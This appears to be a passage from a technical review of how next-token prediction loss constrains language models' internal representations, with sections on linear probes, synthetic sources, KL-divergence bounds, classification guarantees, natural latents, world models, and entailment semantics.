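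These results suggest that ConCA may be useful, but they are weak evidence for the theorem. The correlations measure how closely ConCA's features match the output of a probe, because the true log-posteriors are unknown. The probe computes a linear function of the embedding, and ConCA's encoder is also linear apart from the normalisation, so ConCA has an advantage in matching the probe whatever the embedding contains. The gap between ConCA and the autoencoders also seems to depend on the set-up. In the 2025 paper, one of the same types of autoencoder reached mean correlations of 0.74 and 0.76 on two of the same Pythia models.

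### Simulations and probes of pretrained models

Liu and colleagues first tested the 2025 theorem on artificial data. They generated three hidden binary variables, each influencing the next, with conditional probabilities drawn at random between 0.2 and 0.8. They then created up to 24 observed variables from shuffled encodings of the eight possible configurations. They trained a three-layer network with 256 units per layer to predict one observed variable from the others, and a linear classifier to recover the hidden variables from the network's features. The classifier's accuracy rose with the number of observed variables, because a larger set determines the hidden variables more fully. Classification also worked well in a second set of simulations, with four to eight hidden variables and randomly drawn dependencies. They ran each setting five times.

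The first result agrees with the theorem, but accuracy would be expected to rise anyway, because more observations contain more information about the hidden variables. A classifier also only has to place each context on the right side of a boundary. In the coffee example, the probability of morning, its log-odds and the exact embedding all rise together, so a threshold on any of them would sort the contexts the same way. A stronger test would compute the true log-posteriors, which is possible in a simulation, and measure how much of the embedding a linear mixture of them explains.

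For pretrained models, Liu and colleagues used word pairs that Park and colleagues had compiled in 2023 for 27 concepts, with 4 to 228 pairs per concept. The pairs include "accept" and "accepts", "actor" and "actress", and "Austria" and "Vienna". For each concept, they computed the average difference between the two groups of word vectors and trained a linear classifier to separate the groups. They then scaled the difference directions and classifier weights to the same length and took the dot product of each direction with each classifier's weights. Under the theory, the product should be near 1 when the direction and classifier belong to the same concept, and lower when they don't. In Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 models, the table of products looked roughly like an identity matrix.

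Using the same pairs for both calculations could have produced this match, so Liu and colleagues repeated the test with half of the pairs for the directions and the other half for the classifiers. The pattern held across different random splits and differed from the result with shuffled labels. Eight further contrasts, such as positive and negative words, gave similar results. These checks show that the models represent many of the concepts in a consistent direction across words.

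The theorem claims much more than a consistent direction. A classifier that separates two groups will usually point roughly from one group's average to the other's, whatever function of the posterior the embedding contains. Low values between different concepts are also to be expected, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. An exact identity matrix would have been a problem for the theory. Six of the 27 concepts are the possible changes between four verb forms ("accept", "accepts", "accepting" and "accepted"). If each change has a consistent direction, three of the six determine the other three, so the six cannot produce an identity matrix.

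Liu and colleagues acknowledge that natural text does not allow a direct test because its latent variables are unknown. They try to estimate whether the theorem's remainder is small by using the probabilities from the 27 probes, rescaled to add up to 1, in place of a posterior. The TV distances are at most 0.294, and the product of TV and |log ε| is at most 0.086. But their ε is 0.747, while the theorem needs it to be near zero. The product is small because the logarithm of a number near 1 is small. With ε = 0.01 and the same TV distance, the product would be 1.35.

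The substitute posterior is also unsuitable for this purpose because a text can have several of the 27 concepts at once. If a text certainly had three particular concepts and no others, rescaling would give each of the three a probability of 1/3, and ε would be 0.67 even though nothing was uncertain.

### Why a successful probe on natural text is weak evidence

If a probe identifies a concept in new text with high accuracy, the theorem's conditions may hold, but there are many other possible explanations.

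The probe may be detecting something visible in the input rather than a latent variable. Many of the 27 concepts are marked in the word itself, for example by the ending "-s" or a capital letter. A model that keeps information about its latest word in the last layer will pass the test even if it has learned nothing about hidden causes. In languages with known latent variables, a researcher can distinguish these explanations by choosing contexts that have the same surface features but different posteriors, or the same posteriors but different surface features.

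The number of examples matters too. Fifty pairs give 100 vectors in a space of perhaps 4,096 dimensions, where a linear classifier can separate them into almost any two groups. Liu and colleagues guard against this by testing on new pairs, but that works poorly for small groups. The change from pronoun to possessive has only four pairs, and they warn that its test accuracy is unstable. When they compared the probes with features from a new type of sparse autoencoder, this concept had the highest correlations, between 0.974 and 0.995. But a search through 32,768 unrelated, normally distributed features would find a correlation of about 0.97 on eight words by chance.

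Even a perfect probe tests only the concept that someone chose to label. The theorem concerns the complete set of latent variables, and a probe for tense can't show that the set is complete or that tense belongs to it. High probe accuracy also doesn't establish that the model predicts optimally, because a model can distinguish past from present tense and still have a high excess loss.

A probe's failure to find a concept would also be hard to interpret. The theorem covers the last layer, but concepts are often easier to read from the middle layers, and Liu and colleagues note that some linear patterns weaken before the output. The concept could also be irrelevant to the next token at the position where the probe is applied.

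### Sources whose optimal predictor is known

An artificial source solves several of these problems. A simple type is the hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state can change at random at each step and each state produces tokens with its own probabilities. For example, the hidden state could be the time of day, with "coffee" and "tea" as likely as before and a 0.9 probability that the state stays the same from one token to the next.

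At the start, morning has a probability of 0.5. If the first token is "coffee", Bayes' rule raises this to 0.8. The state may then change, so at the next token the probability of morning is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The optimal probability of another "coffee" is therefore 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644, and the lowest achievable loss is 0.651 nats. A researcher can repeat this calculation after any sequence. The probabilities of the hidden states at each step are an ideal observer's belief state.

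With these numbers, one can measure a trained model's excess loss after every context instead of estimating an average, and compare its vectors with the true belief states. One can also test which function of the belief the vectors contain. Between beliefs of 0.1 and 0.9, the exact embedding in this example is closer to linear in the probability of morning than in its log-odds. A classifier would work equally well whether the vectors contained the probability or the log-odds, but a regression on known beliefs could distinguish the two.

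Controlled sources also allow experiments on cause and effect. Picozzi constructed eight pairs of synthetic languages. The languages in each pair had the same token frequencies and average uncertainty about the next token, but different rules for which tokens follow which contexts. He trained a transformer and two recurrent architectures on them, each in two sizes, and compared models with equal predictive accuracy. Switching from one language to the other reproduced more than 99 percent of the squared difference between the two languages' output geometries. Changing the architecture while keeping the language had almost no effect. In all eight pairs, the models' geometry was closer to that of the language they had learned than to that of the other language.

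Token frequencies were equal, so they cannot explain the difference, although they could explain the periodic patterns in number embeddings. The experiment therefore shows that the language's conditional probabilities determined the models' output geometry. But output geometry consists of distances between predictions, so any model that predicts almost perfectly must get those distances almost right. Picozzi did not show that the networks' internal vectors contained the languages' hidden states.

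Picozzi proves a related result about the read-out subspace, the set of directions through which the last layer affects predictions. Under certain conditions, including a finite set of contexts, a model whose subspace is a distance d from the source's must have an excess loss of at least c · d², where c is a positive constant that depends on the source. Halving the largest distance this bound allows therefore requires reducing the excess loss to a quarter of its value. The guarantee can be weak if c is tiny. The subspace also shows only where the relevant information is, not which latent variable each direction stands for.

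When Picozzi tested this relation in Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the loss did grow in proportion to the squared distance. The reference subspace isn't known for natural text, so he had to estimate it from a stronger model. In a synthetic language, he could have calculated it from the rules.

A model's success on eight pairs of synthetic languages shows that next-token training can recover a known structure from suitable data. It doesn't show that English has latent variables of the same kind, or that a model has seen enough varied English to learn them. Evidence from artificial sources applies to ordinary text only by analogy, so its strength depends on how closely the two resemble each other.

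### Components that the unembedding ignores

A model can predict every token perfectly and still keep information in its last layer that has no effect on its predictions. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, constructs an example in which the hidden vector has two parts, T and s. The model's output depends only on T, which contains everything needed to calculate the next-token probabilities. The other part, s, takes a random step each time a token arrives, but the loss is still as low as it can be.

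This example violates the diversity condition, because the unembeddings don't vary in the direction of s, so neither version of the concept theorem covers it. But a probe could still easily read s. If s recorded the colour of a character's coat, the probe would identify the colour correctly even though the colour didn't affect the prediction.

The hidden part can matter for models that feed their own vectors back as input instead of writing a token, as some recent systems do to reason between words. Hong considers a model that predicts its next vector from the current one. The best prediction of s is its current value, and each random step adds an average squared error of ρ, so the error is Hρ after H steps without new text. With ρ = 1, it reaches 8 after eight steps, even though the model's loss on ordinary text is still optimal.

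Conversely, a latent variable may shape the text without appearing in the part of the embedding that affects the next token. For example, a source might write "left" or "right" with equal probability, then always "step", and then the first word again. The token after the first word is "step" in either case, so an optimal predictor can use the same embedding for "left" and "right". It must distinguish them one token later, which a transformer can do by attending to information about the first word kept in its lower layers. A probe on the last layer at the first word might therefore not detect the direction, even though the direction is the source's only latent variable.

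Hong draws the same distinction in general terms: having enough information to predict the next token is a weaker property than having enough to predict several future tokens. Next-token theorems describe the weaker property, at one position and in one layer. To recover a variable that affects only later text, a researcher would need to examine several positions or test the model's predictions for longer continuations.

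## Which claims about meaning and behaviour tolerate prediction error

Some conclusions about a language model change only slightly when its predictions are slightly wrong, while others can fail completely even when the excess loss is tiny. How well a conclusion holds depends mostly on whether it concerns probabilities or their logarithms, and on how common the relevant contexts are in the training text.

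### Distances between predictions

A small KL divergence guarantees a small root-probability distance, the measure that Picozzi used to compare models' predictions. (Half its square is known as the squared Hellinger distance.) Call this distance r. Since each distribution adds up to 1, expanding the square gives

r² = Σ (√p(y) − √q(y))² = 2 − 2 Σ √(p(y) q(y)).

The logarithm of a positive number t is never greater than t − 1. Taking t = √(q(y)/p(y)) gives

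KL(p ‖ q) = −2 Σ p(y) log √(q(y)/p(y)) ≥ 2 Σ p(y) (1 − √(q(y)/p(y))) = r².

This bound doesn't depend on a minimum probability or the vocabulary size. In the pot of tea example, the two models that disagreed about "milk" and "coffee" had a logit distance of 4.2, but r is only about 0.05. The square root of a small probability is still small, while the logarithm of that probability can be a large negative number.

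Averaged over contexts, r² is at most the excess loss ε, so a model's root-mean-square distance from the source is at most √ε. For an excess loss of 0.16 nats, the lower estimate for Chinchilla, this bound is 0.4. By the triangle inequality, two such models are at most 0.8 apart, while distributions with no token in common are 1.41 apart.

The bound extends to output geometry. If a model's predictions after contexts x and x′ are at distances r(x) and r(x′) from the source's, the distance between the two predictions differs from the true distance by at most r(x) + r(x′). Over random pairs of contexts, the root-mean-square error in this distance is at most 2√ε. Picozzi proves a similar result for Fisher–Rao distances, which are measured along the curved surface on which the root-probability vectors lie.

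For pairs of models with the same tokenizer, he also calculated the lowest rank agreement between output geometries that the models' measured disagreements would allow. The minimum was between 0.61 and 0.67, and the actual agreement was between 0.76 and 0.83. Agreement exceeded the minimum because most of the models' disagreements hardly affected which contexts were close together.

Despite these disagreements, models share some information about meaning. Picozzi trained a linear probe to recognise eight semantic categories in one model and applied it to others. Its accuracy was 0.66, compared with 0.72 within a model and 0.125 by chance. Models' predictions also became gradually more like people's as the models grew. The mean squared distance between Pythia models' sentence completions and human ones fell from about 0.34 at 70 million parameters to 0.30 at 2.8 billion.

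### Classification from predicted probabilities

In *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) prove a bound for text classification. They first observe that completing a sentence can solve many such tasks. To find out whether a film review is positive, one can add "This movie is" and compare the probabilities of words such as "good" and "boring".

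They call a task natural if a weighted sum of the true next-token probabilities nearly solves it. Each token y must have a weight v(y) between −B and B such that the score Σ v(y) p(y | x) has an average classification loss of at most t. One suitable loss is the hinge loss. It is 0 if the score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1, and it grows as the score moves the other way. A useless classifier that always gives a score of 0 has a hinge loss of 1.

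If a model's excess loss is ε, the best linear classifier on its predicted probabilities has a loss of at most

t + √(2B²ε/γ).

Here γ measures how well the training corpus covers the task. If the task's texts are a random sample from one percent of the corpus, γ is 0.01. The proof has three steps:

1. Replacing the true probabilities with the model's changes the score by Σ v(y)(q(y | x) − p(y | x)), and the classification loss changes by no more than the score does.

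2. The mean squared change over the task's texts is at most 1/γ times the mean over the whole corpus. In the worst case, all of the model's errors are on the task's texts.

3. For each context, the change is at most B times the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, the square of that sum is at most twice the KL divergence.

The table gives the resulting bounds for three values of the excess loss, with B = 2 for classification.

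| Excess loss (nats) | Distance from the source | Error in distances between contexts | Added classification loss, γ = 1 | Added classification loss, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 11.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

At an excess loss of 0.16 nats, the classification bound is no better than the useless classifier. But it improves steadily as the excess loss falls, and at 0.0001 nats it is informative even for a task that covers one percent of the corpus. The bound on logit distance needed an excess loss below 0.00000004 nats, even in its best case.

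B depends on how probable the informative words are. A score can reach 1 only if B is at least 1 divided by the total probability of those words, so with B = 2 their probabilities must total at least half. In the tea example, a classifier that tests whether "milk" is more probable than "coffee" would need a B of about 556, because the two probabilities differ by only 0.0018. With an excess loss of only 0.0053 nats, the bound would still be 57. The theorem therefore gives a useful guarantee for distinctions between likely tokens, but for unlikely ones it has the same weakness as other bounds based on KL divergence.

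A prompt such as "This movie is" makes the informative words more probable, which should reduce B. Saunshi and colleagues tested this with a small GPT-2 model on sentences from film reviews. A linear classifier using the probabilities of about 30 chosen words was right 82.6 percent of the time without a prompt and 85.4 percent with one. On news articles in four categories, the prompt raised accuracy from 83.8 to 86.1 percent. They also found that classification error fell roughly in line with √ε.

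The theorem is about predicted probabilities, not embeddings. A second version applies to the average of the unembeddings, weighted by the predicted probabilities. This version compares the model only with the best possible model that has the same unembeddings, so the softmax bottleneck does not weaken it. To extend the result to the embedding f(x), Saunshi and colleagues assume that log Z is a quadratic function of the embedding, which would make the weighted average a linear function of f(x). In GPT-2, the best linear fit left 18 to 39 percent of the average's squared length unexplained, depending on the dataset. Yet classifiers on f(x) did better than classifiers on the weighted average, scoring 87.5 percent against 83.3 percent on the film reviews. Saunshi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not explain this difference.

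### Latent variables that two parts of a text share

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a latent variable in one model must also be present in another that makes the same predictions. Their theorem allows for errors, measured by KL divergence.

Take the two halves of a text, X₁ and X₂. A variable Λ mediates between them if they are independent once Λ is known. A variable Λ′ is redundant if each half alone determines it, as either half of a text usually reveals its language. For approximate cases, the mediation error ε_med is the KL divergence from the true joint distribution to one in which the halves are independent given Λ. The redundancy error ε_red is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after reading only one half. The theorem bounds the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains for someone who knows Λ:

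H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

A short argument shows why. Write I for mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + ε_red ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + 2ε_red.

The first inequality holds because, given X₁, the uncertainty about Λ′ is at most ε_red. The second holds because X₂ also determines Λ′ up to ε_red, so X₁ can provide at most ε_red more information about Λ′ than about X₂. The remaining mutual information is the mediation error.

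In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The bias exactly mediates between the batches. Whether most tosses in a batch came up heads is nearly redundant, with a redundancy error of 0.058 bits, because the two batches usually agree. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about whether most tosses in a batch came up heads.

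A variable that both mediates and is redundant is a natural latent. For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a natural latent of two distant portions of it. Any two natural latents of the same observations determine each other. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only a natural latent must be a function of every other mediating latent. Either half of the text is itself a mediator, so a latent that is a function of every mediator must be a function of each half.

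These conditions are hard to meet in ordinary text, and a natural latent need not exist. The language a text is written in is redundant but doesn't mediate, since two halves in the same language still share a topic, characters and style. The theorem can still show that another model's latent determines the language, but only if that latent mediates to within a small fraction of a bit. If two languages are equally likely, knowing which one is used gives 1 bit of information, so the bound is useless once ε_med reaches 1 bit. A latent that omitted the name of a character mentioned in both halves could easily have a larger error than that.

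A recurrent network compresses everything it has read into one state. The first half of a text can influence the rest only through that state, so the state mediates exactly between them under the model's own distribution. A transformer keeps vectors for every earlier token, and together these also mediate, but they contain practically the whole first half, so the theorem adds little. The theorem doesn't show that a linear probe could read the latent in either architecture.

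The theorem also assumes that both models assign the same probabilities to the observations. A lemma in an appendix of *Natural Latents* relaxes this assumption. If a distribution Q factorises in a certain way and KL(P ‖ Q) is at most ε, then P factorises in the same way with an error of at most ε. If P is the source and Q is a trained model whose latent mediates exactly, KL(P ‖ Q) replaces the mediation error.

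However, this divergence is measured over whole texts, so it grows with their length. At 0.16 nats per token, a text of 1,000 tokens has a divergence of 160 nats, or about 231 bits. For a concept worth 1 bit, the guarantee holds only for texts of up to four tokens.

### Behaviour outside the training distribution

The classification bound becomes infinite as γ approaches zero, so it gives no guarantee for contexts that never occur in the training text. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that many properties people value in language models depend on such contexts. Models with zero or nearly zero KL divergence can behave very differently. The argument uses the term ε-non-identifiability, and Nelson and colleagues describe it as extending the failure of KL divergence from representations to other properties of language models.

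One of the three properties that Reizinger and colleagues discuss is whether a model that has learned two rules together keeps following one when a prompt breaks the other. Suppose every training text is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The prompt "bba" breaks the rule that the a's come first. One model might add another "a" to make the numbers equal, while another might stop immediately. The prompt has zero probability in the source, so both models can have zero excess loss.

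The second property is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Average loss constrains this ability only weakly, because such prompts can occur in the source but are so rare that even large errors on them hardly affect the loss.

The third is how well a model responds to fine-tuning, which can differ even between models that make identical predictions on every input. For example, a model has a linearly equivalent counterpart with embeddings ten times as long and unembeddings a tenth as long. A step of gradient descent on the unembeddings moves each one along the embedding f(x) by an amount proportional to the length of f(x). The resulting change in the logit is proportional to the square of that length, so it is 100 times as large in the second model. A smaller learning rate would correct this. But if only one direction were stretched, the second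 model would learn faster along that direction than along the others, and a smaller learning rate would not correct the difference.

These arguments show what the loss leaves open, not what training does. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) provides experimental evidence that the differences occur in practice. It compares models with the same pretraining loss on later tasks, and reports three patterns:

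- Models tend to keep improving on later tasks when training continues after the pretraining loss has converged.
- Models trained by standard algorithms do better than adversarially trained ones.
- Larger models do better than smaller ones.

In the first two comparisons the architecture is also the same, so the differences must come from the training procedure. The paper concludes that standard training favours solutions that transfer well, even though other solutions have the same loss. This does not contradict the classification theorem, which puts the same upper limit on two models with equal excess loss but allows one to do much better than the other. Performance after pretraining can also depend on parts of the network that hardly affect next-token probabilities.

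### A street map reconstructed from next turns

Even within the training distribution, a model can predict the next step well without accurately representing the underlying situation. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tests this with models trained on turn-by-turn records of taxi rides in New York City. A model could in principle learn the street map by learning to predict the next turn. These models predicted next turns almost perfectly, but the maps reconstructed from them were incoherent.

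The paper uses the Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the study of formal languages, to explain the difficulty. Two states of a system are different if some sequence of steps, which may be long, is possible from one but not from the other. For example, two street corners might offer the same options for the next turn and differ only in that a route from one of them meets a dead end five blocks later. A model that confused the corners could still give the correct options for the next turn. A better test checks whether a model allows the same longer continuations after two routes to the same corner, and different ones after routes to different corners.

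The loss is also a poor measure of whether a model avoids impossible routes. If a model gives illegal turns a total probability of 0.001 at every corner and is otherwise correct, its excess loss is only 0.001 nats per turn. But on a route of 100 turns, the chance of at least one illegal turn is almost 10 percent. A map drawn from many such routes would contain many streets that do not exist. A map is coherent only if every connection is right, and a low average loss per turn cannot guarantee that.

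### Entailment in an ideal model

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that if speakers choose sentences in a certain way, the exact probabilities of texts reveal which sentences entail which.

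Their simplest speaker chooses at random among all true sentences. For this speaker, x entails y exactly when the text "x y" is as probable as "x x". Suppose John is equally likely to have no cats, one or two, and the speaker can say "John has a cat", say "John has two cats" or stop, which counts as a sentence that is always true. The text "John has two cats. John has a cat." has probability 1/3 × 1/9, about 0.037, and so does "John has two cats" said twice. "John has a cat. John has two cats." also has probability 0.037, but "John has a cat" said twice has probability 0.120. The difference comes from the one-cat case, where the speaker can repeat the first sentence but can't truthfully add the second.

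Real speakers try to be informative and brief. The paper's main theorem therefore uses Gricean speakers, named after the philosopher Paul Grice. Such a speaker is more likely to choose a sentence the more new information it gives the listener and the less effort it costs. The score for entailment is

score(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / p(x, end) ] − log [ p(y, y) / p(y, end) ],

where "end" means that the speaker stops. If x entails y, then saying y after x gives the listener no new information, just like saying y twice. Both ratios then depend only on the effort of saying y, so the score is zero. A new and compatible sentence should score higher, and a contradiction lower. As published, the theorem states that the score is zero only for entailment, but a later erratum notes that it can also be zero when y nearly contradicts x.

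The theorem needs accurate probabilities for texts that hardly ever occur, in particular a sentence followed by itself. Merrill and colleagues point out that a low loss doesn't guarantee these. For example, if such a text has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ and a model makes it 1,000 times too probable, the score changes by 6.9 but the loss rises by only about 10⁻¹² nats. Counting sentences in a corpus doesn't solve the problem either, because they estimate that reliable scores would take about 10¹⁰ training sentences for four-word sentences and 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences.

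They then tested the method on an artificial language with three possible situations and seven utterances, using texts generated by a simulated Gricean speaker. Trained on up to 10 million texts, a simple model that predicts each utterance from the previous two scored entailed pairs much closer to zero than other pairs, and it needed less data than counting did. They doubted that neural models of the time would do as well on natural language.

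### Entailment in real models

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the score to twelve models, from GPT-2 with 117 million parameters to Llama-2 with 70 billion. They used four large collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment, and five artificial sets that each test one construction. They measured how often a random entailed pair scores higher than a random pair without entailment. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the theory predicts less than that if the non-entailed sentences are new and compatible.

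On all four large collections, the value was generally above 50 percent. The score did contain information about entailment, but entailed sentences were more probable than expected, whereas the theorem implies they should be less probable. Either the models estimate the probabilities badly, or people don't choose sentences as Gricean speakers do.

On the large collections, the reversal was stronger in models with a lower loss, the opposite of what we would expect if bad estimates caused it. It also grew during the training of a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, rising sharply after about a billion tokens.

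Contradictions could explain part of this, since under the theory they should score lower than entailments. When the researchers left contradictions out, the reversal remained, but its link with the models' loss was weaker in some cases.

Transformers tend to copy earlier text, so they may overestimate the probability of a repeated sentence, the quantity the 2022 paper warned about. But this can't explain the whole reversal. Merrill and colleagues also used a regression to weight the four log-probabilities in the score. The two terms that involve x, log p(x, y) and log p(x, end), received weights with reversed signs. The other two, including the one for the repeated sentence, generally received smaller weights. So the models assign a higher probability to a sentence after x if x entails it, regardless of the probabilities they assign to repeated sentences.

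The 2022 simulation supports the same conclusion. Its model was imperfect but its speaker was truly Gricean, and the score worked as the theorem predicts. Prediction errors alone therefore don't reverse the signal, at least in a very small language with a very simple model.

Other evidence about speakers doesn't depend on the score. Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and other texts for sentences that the previous five sentences already entail. They kept cases on which two trained classifiers agreed, then removed mistakes by hand. Between 0.24 and 1.88 percent of sentences qualified, depending on the source. They roughly estimate that Gricean speakers would produce such sentences at most about 0.005 percent of the time. About 44 percent of the examples were repetitions, often for emphasis, and 36 percent were summaries or conclusions.

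This shows that the assumption about speakers is false, but not that redundancy is common enough to reverse the score. Merrill and colleagues tried two repairs. In the first, speakers repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. The theory then predicts that repeating x several times in the score should restore the original direction, but the score stayed reversed. In the second, an explanation makes the conclusion that follows it easier to process. The score then becomes

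score(x, y) = original value + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y),

where Δ(x, y) is the effort that hearing x first saves. If x saves enough effort, entailed sentences can score higher than others. This fits the many summaries and conclusions in the corpus, but the theory doesn't say how large Δ should be, so it could accommodate almost any result.

The artificial sets are harder to explain. The reversed score worked better for passives, such as "Olivia saw Mia" followed by "Mia was seen" or "Olivia was seen". The two continuations use almost the same words, so shared vocabulary can't explain the difference. The original direction worked better for sentences with "and" and "or", possibly because "I saw James" doesn't prepare the listener for the mention of Olivia in "I saw James or Olivia". An error that affected all predictions in the same way would not produce these mixed results, although more complicated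 errors might.

The wrong assumption about speakers is therefore the better-supported explanation for the reversal, while prediction errors probably explain some of the noise. Merrill and colleagues accept that systematic errors in the models could still be the cause. Counting sentences in a corpus could help settle the question, because it needs no language model. A corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the size of Chinchilla's, contains tens of billions of sentences, which by the 2022 estimate is enough for sentences of four words. If the counts also showed the reversal, the models' errors could not be its cause.

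A more general theorem in the 2022 paper doesn't depend on Gricean speakers. If any two different assignments of entailments would give at least one text different probabilities, then the exact probabilities of all texts determine which sentences entail which. But the theorem gives no formula for finding the entailments, and the only text that distinguishes two assignments could be so rare that even the lowest realistic loss wouldn't ensure that a model gets its probability right.
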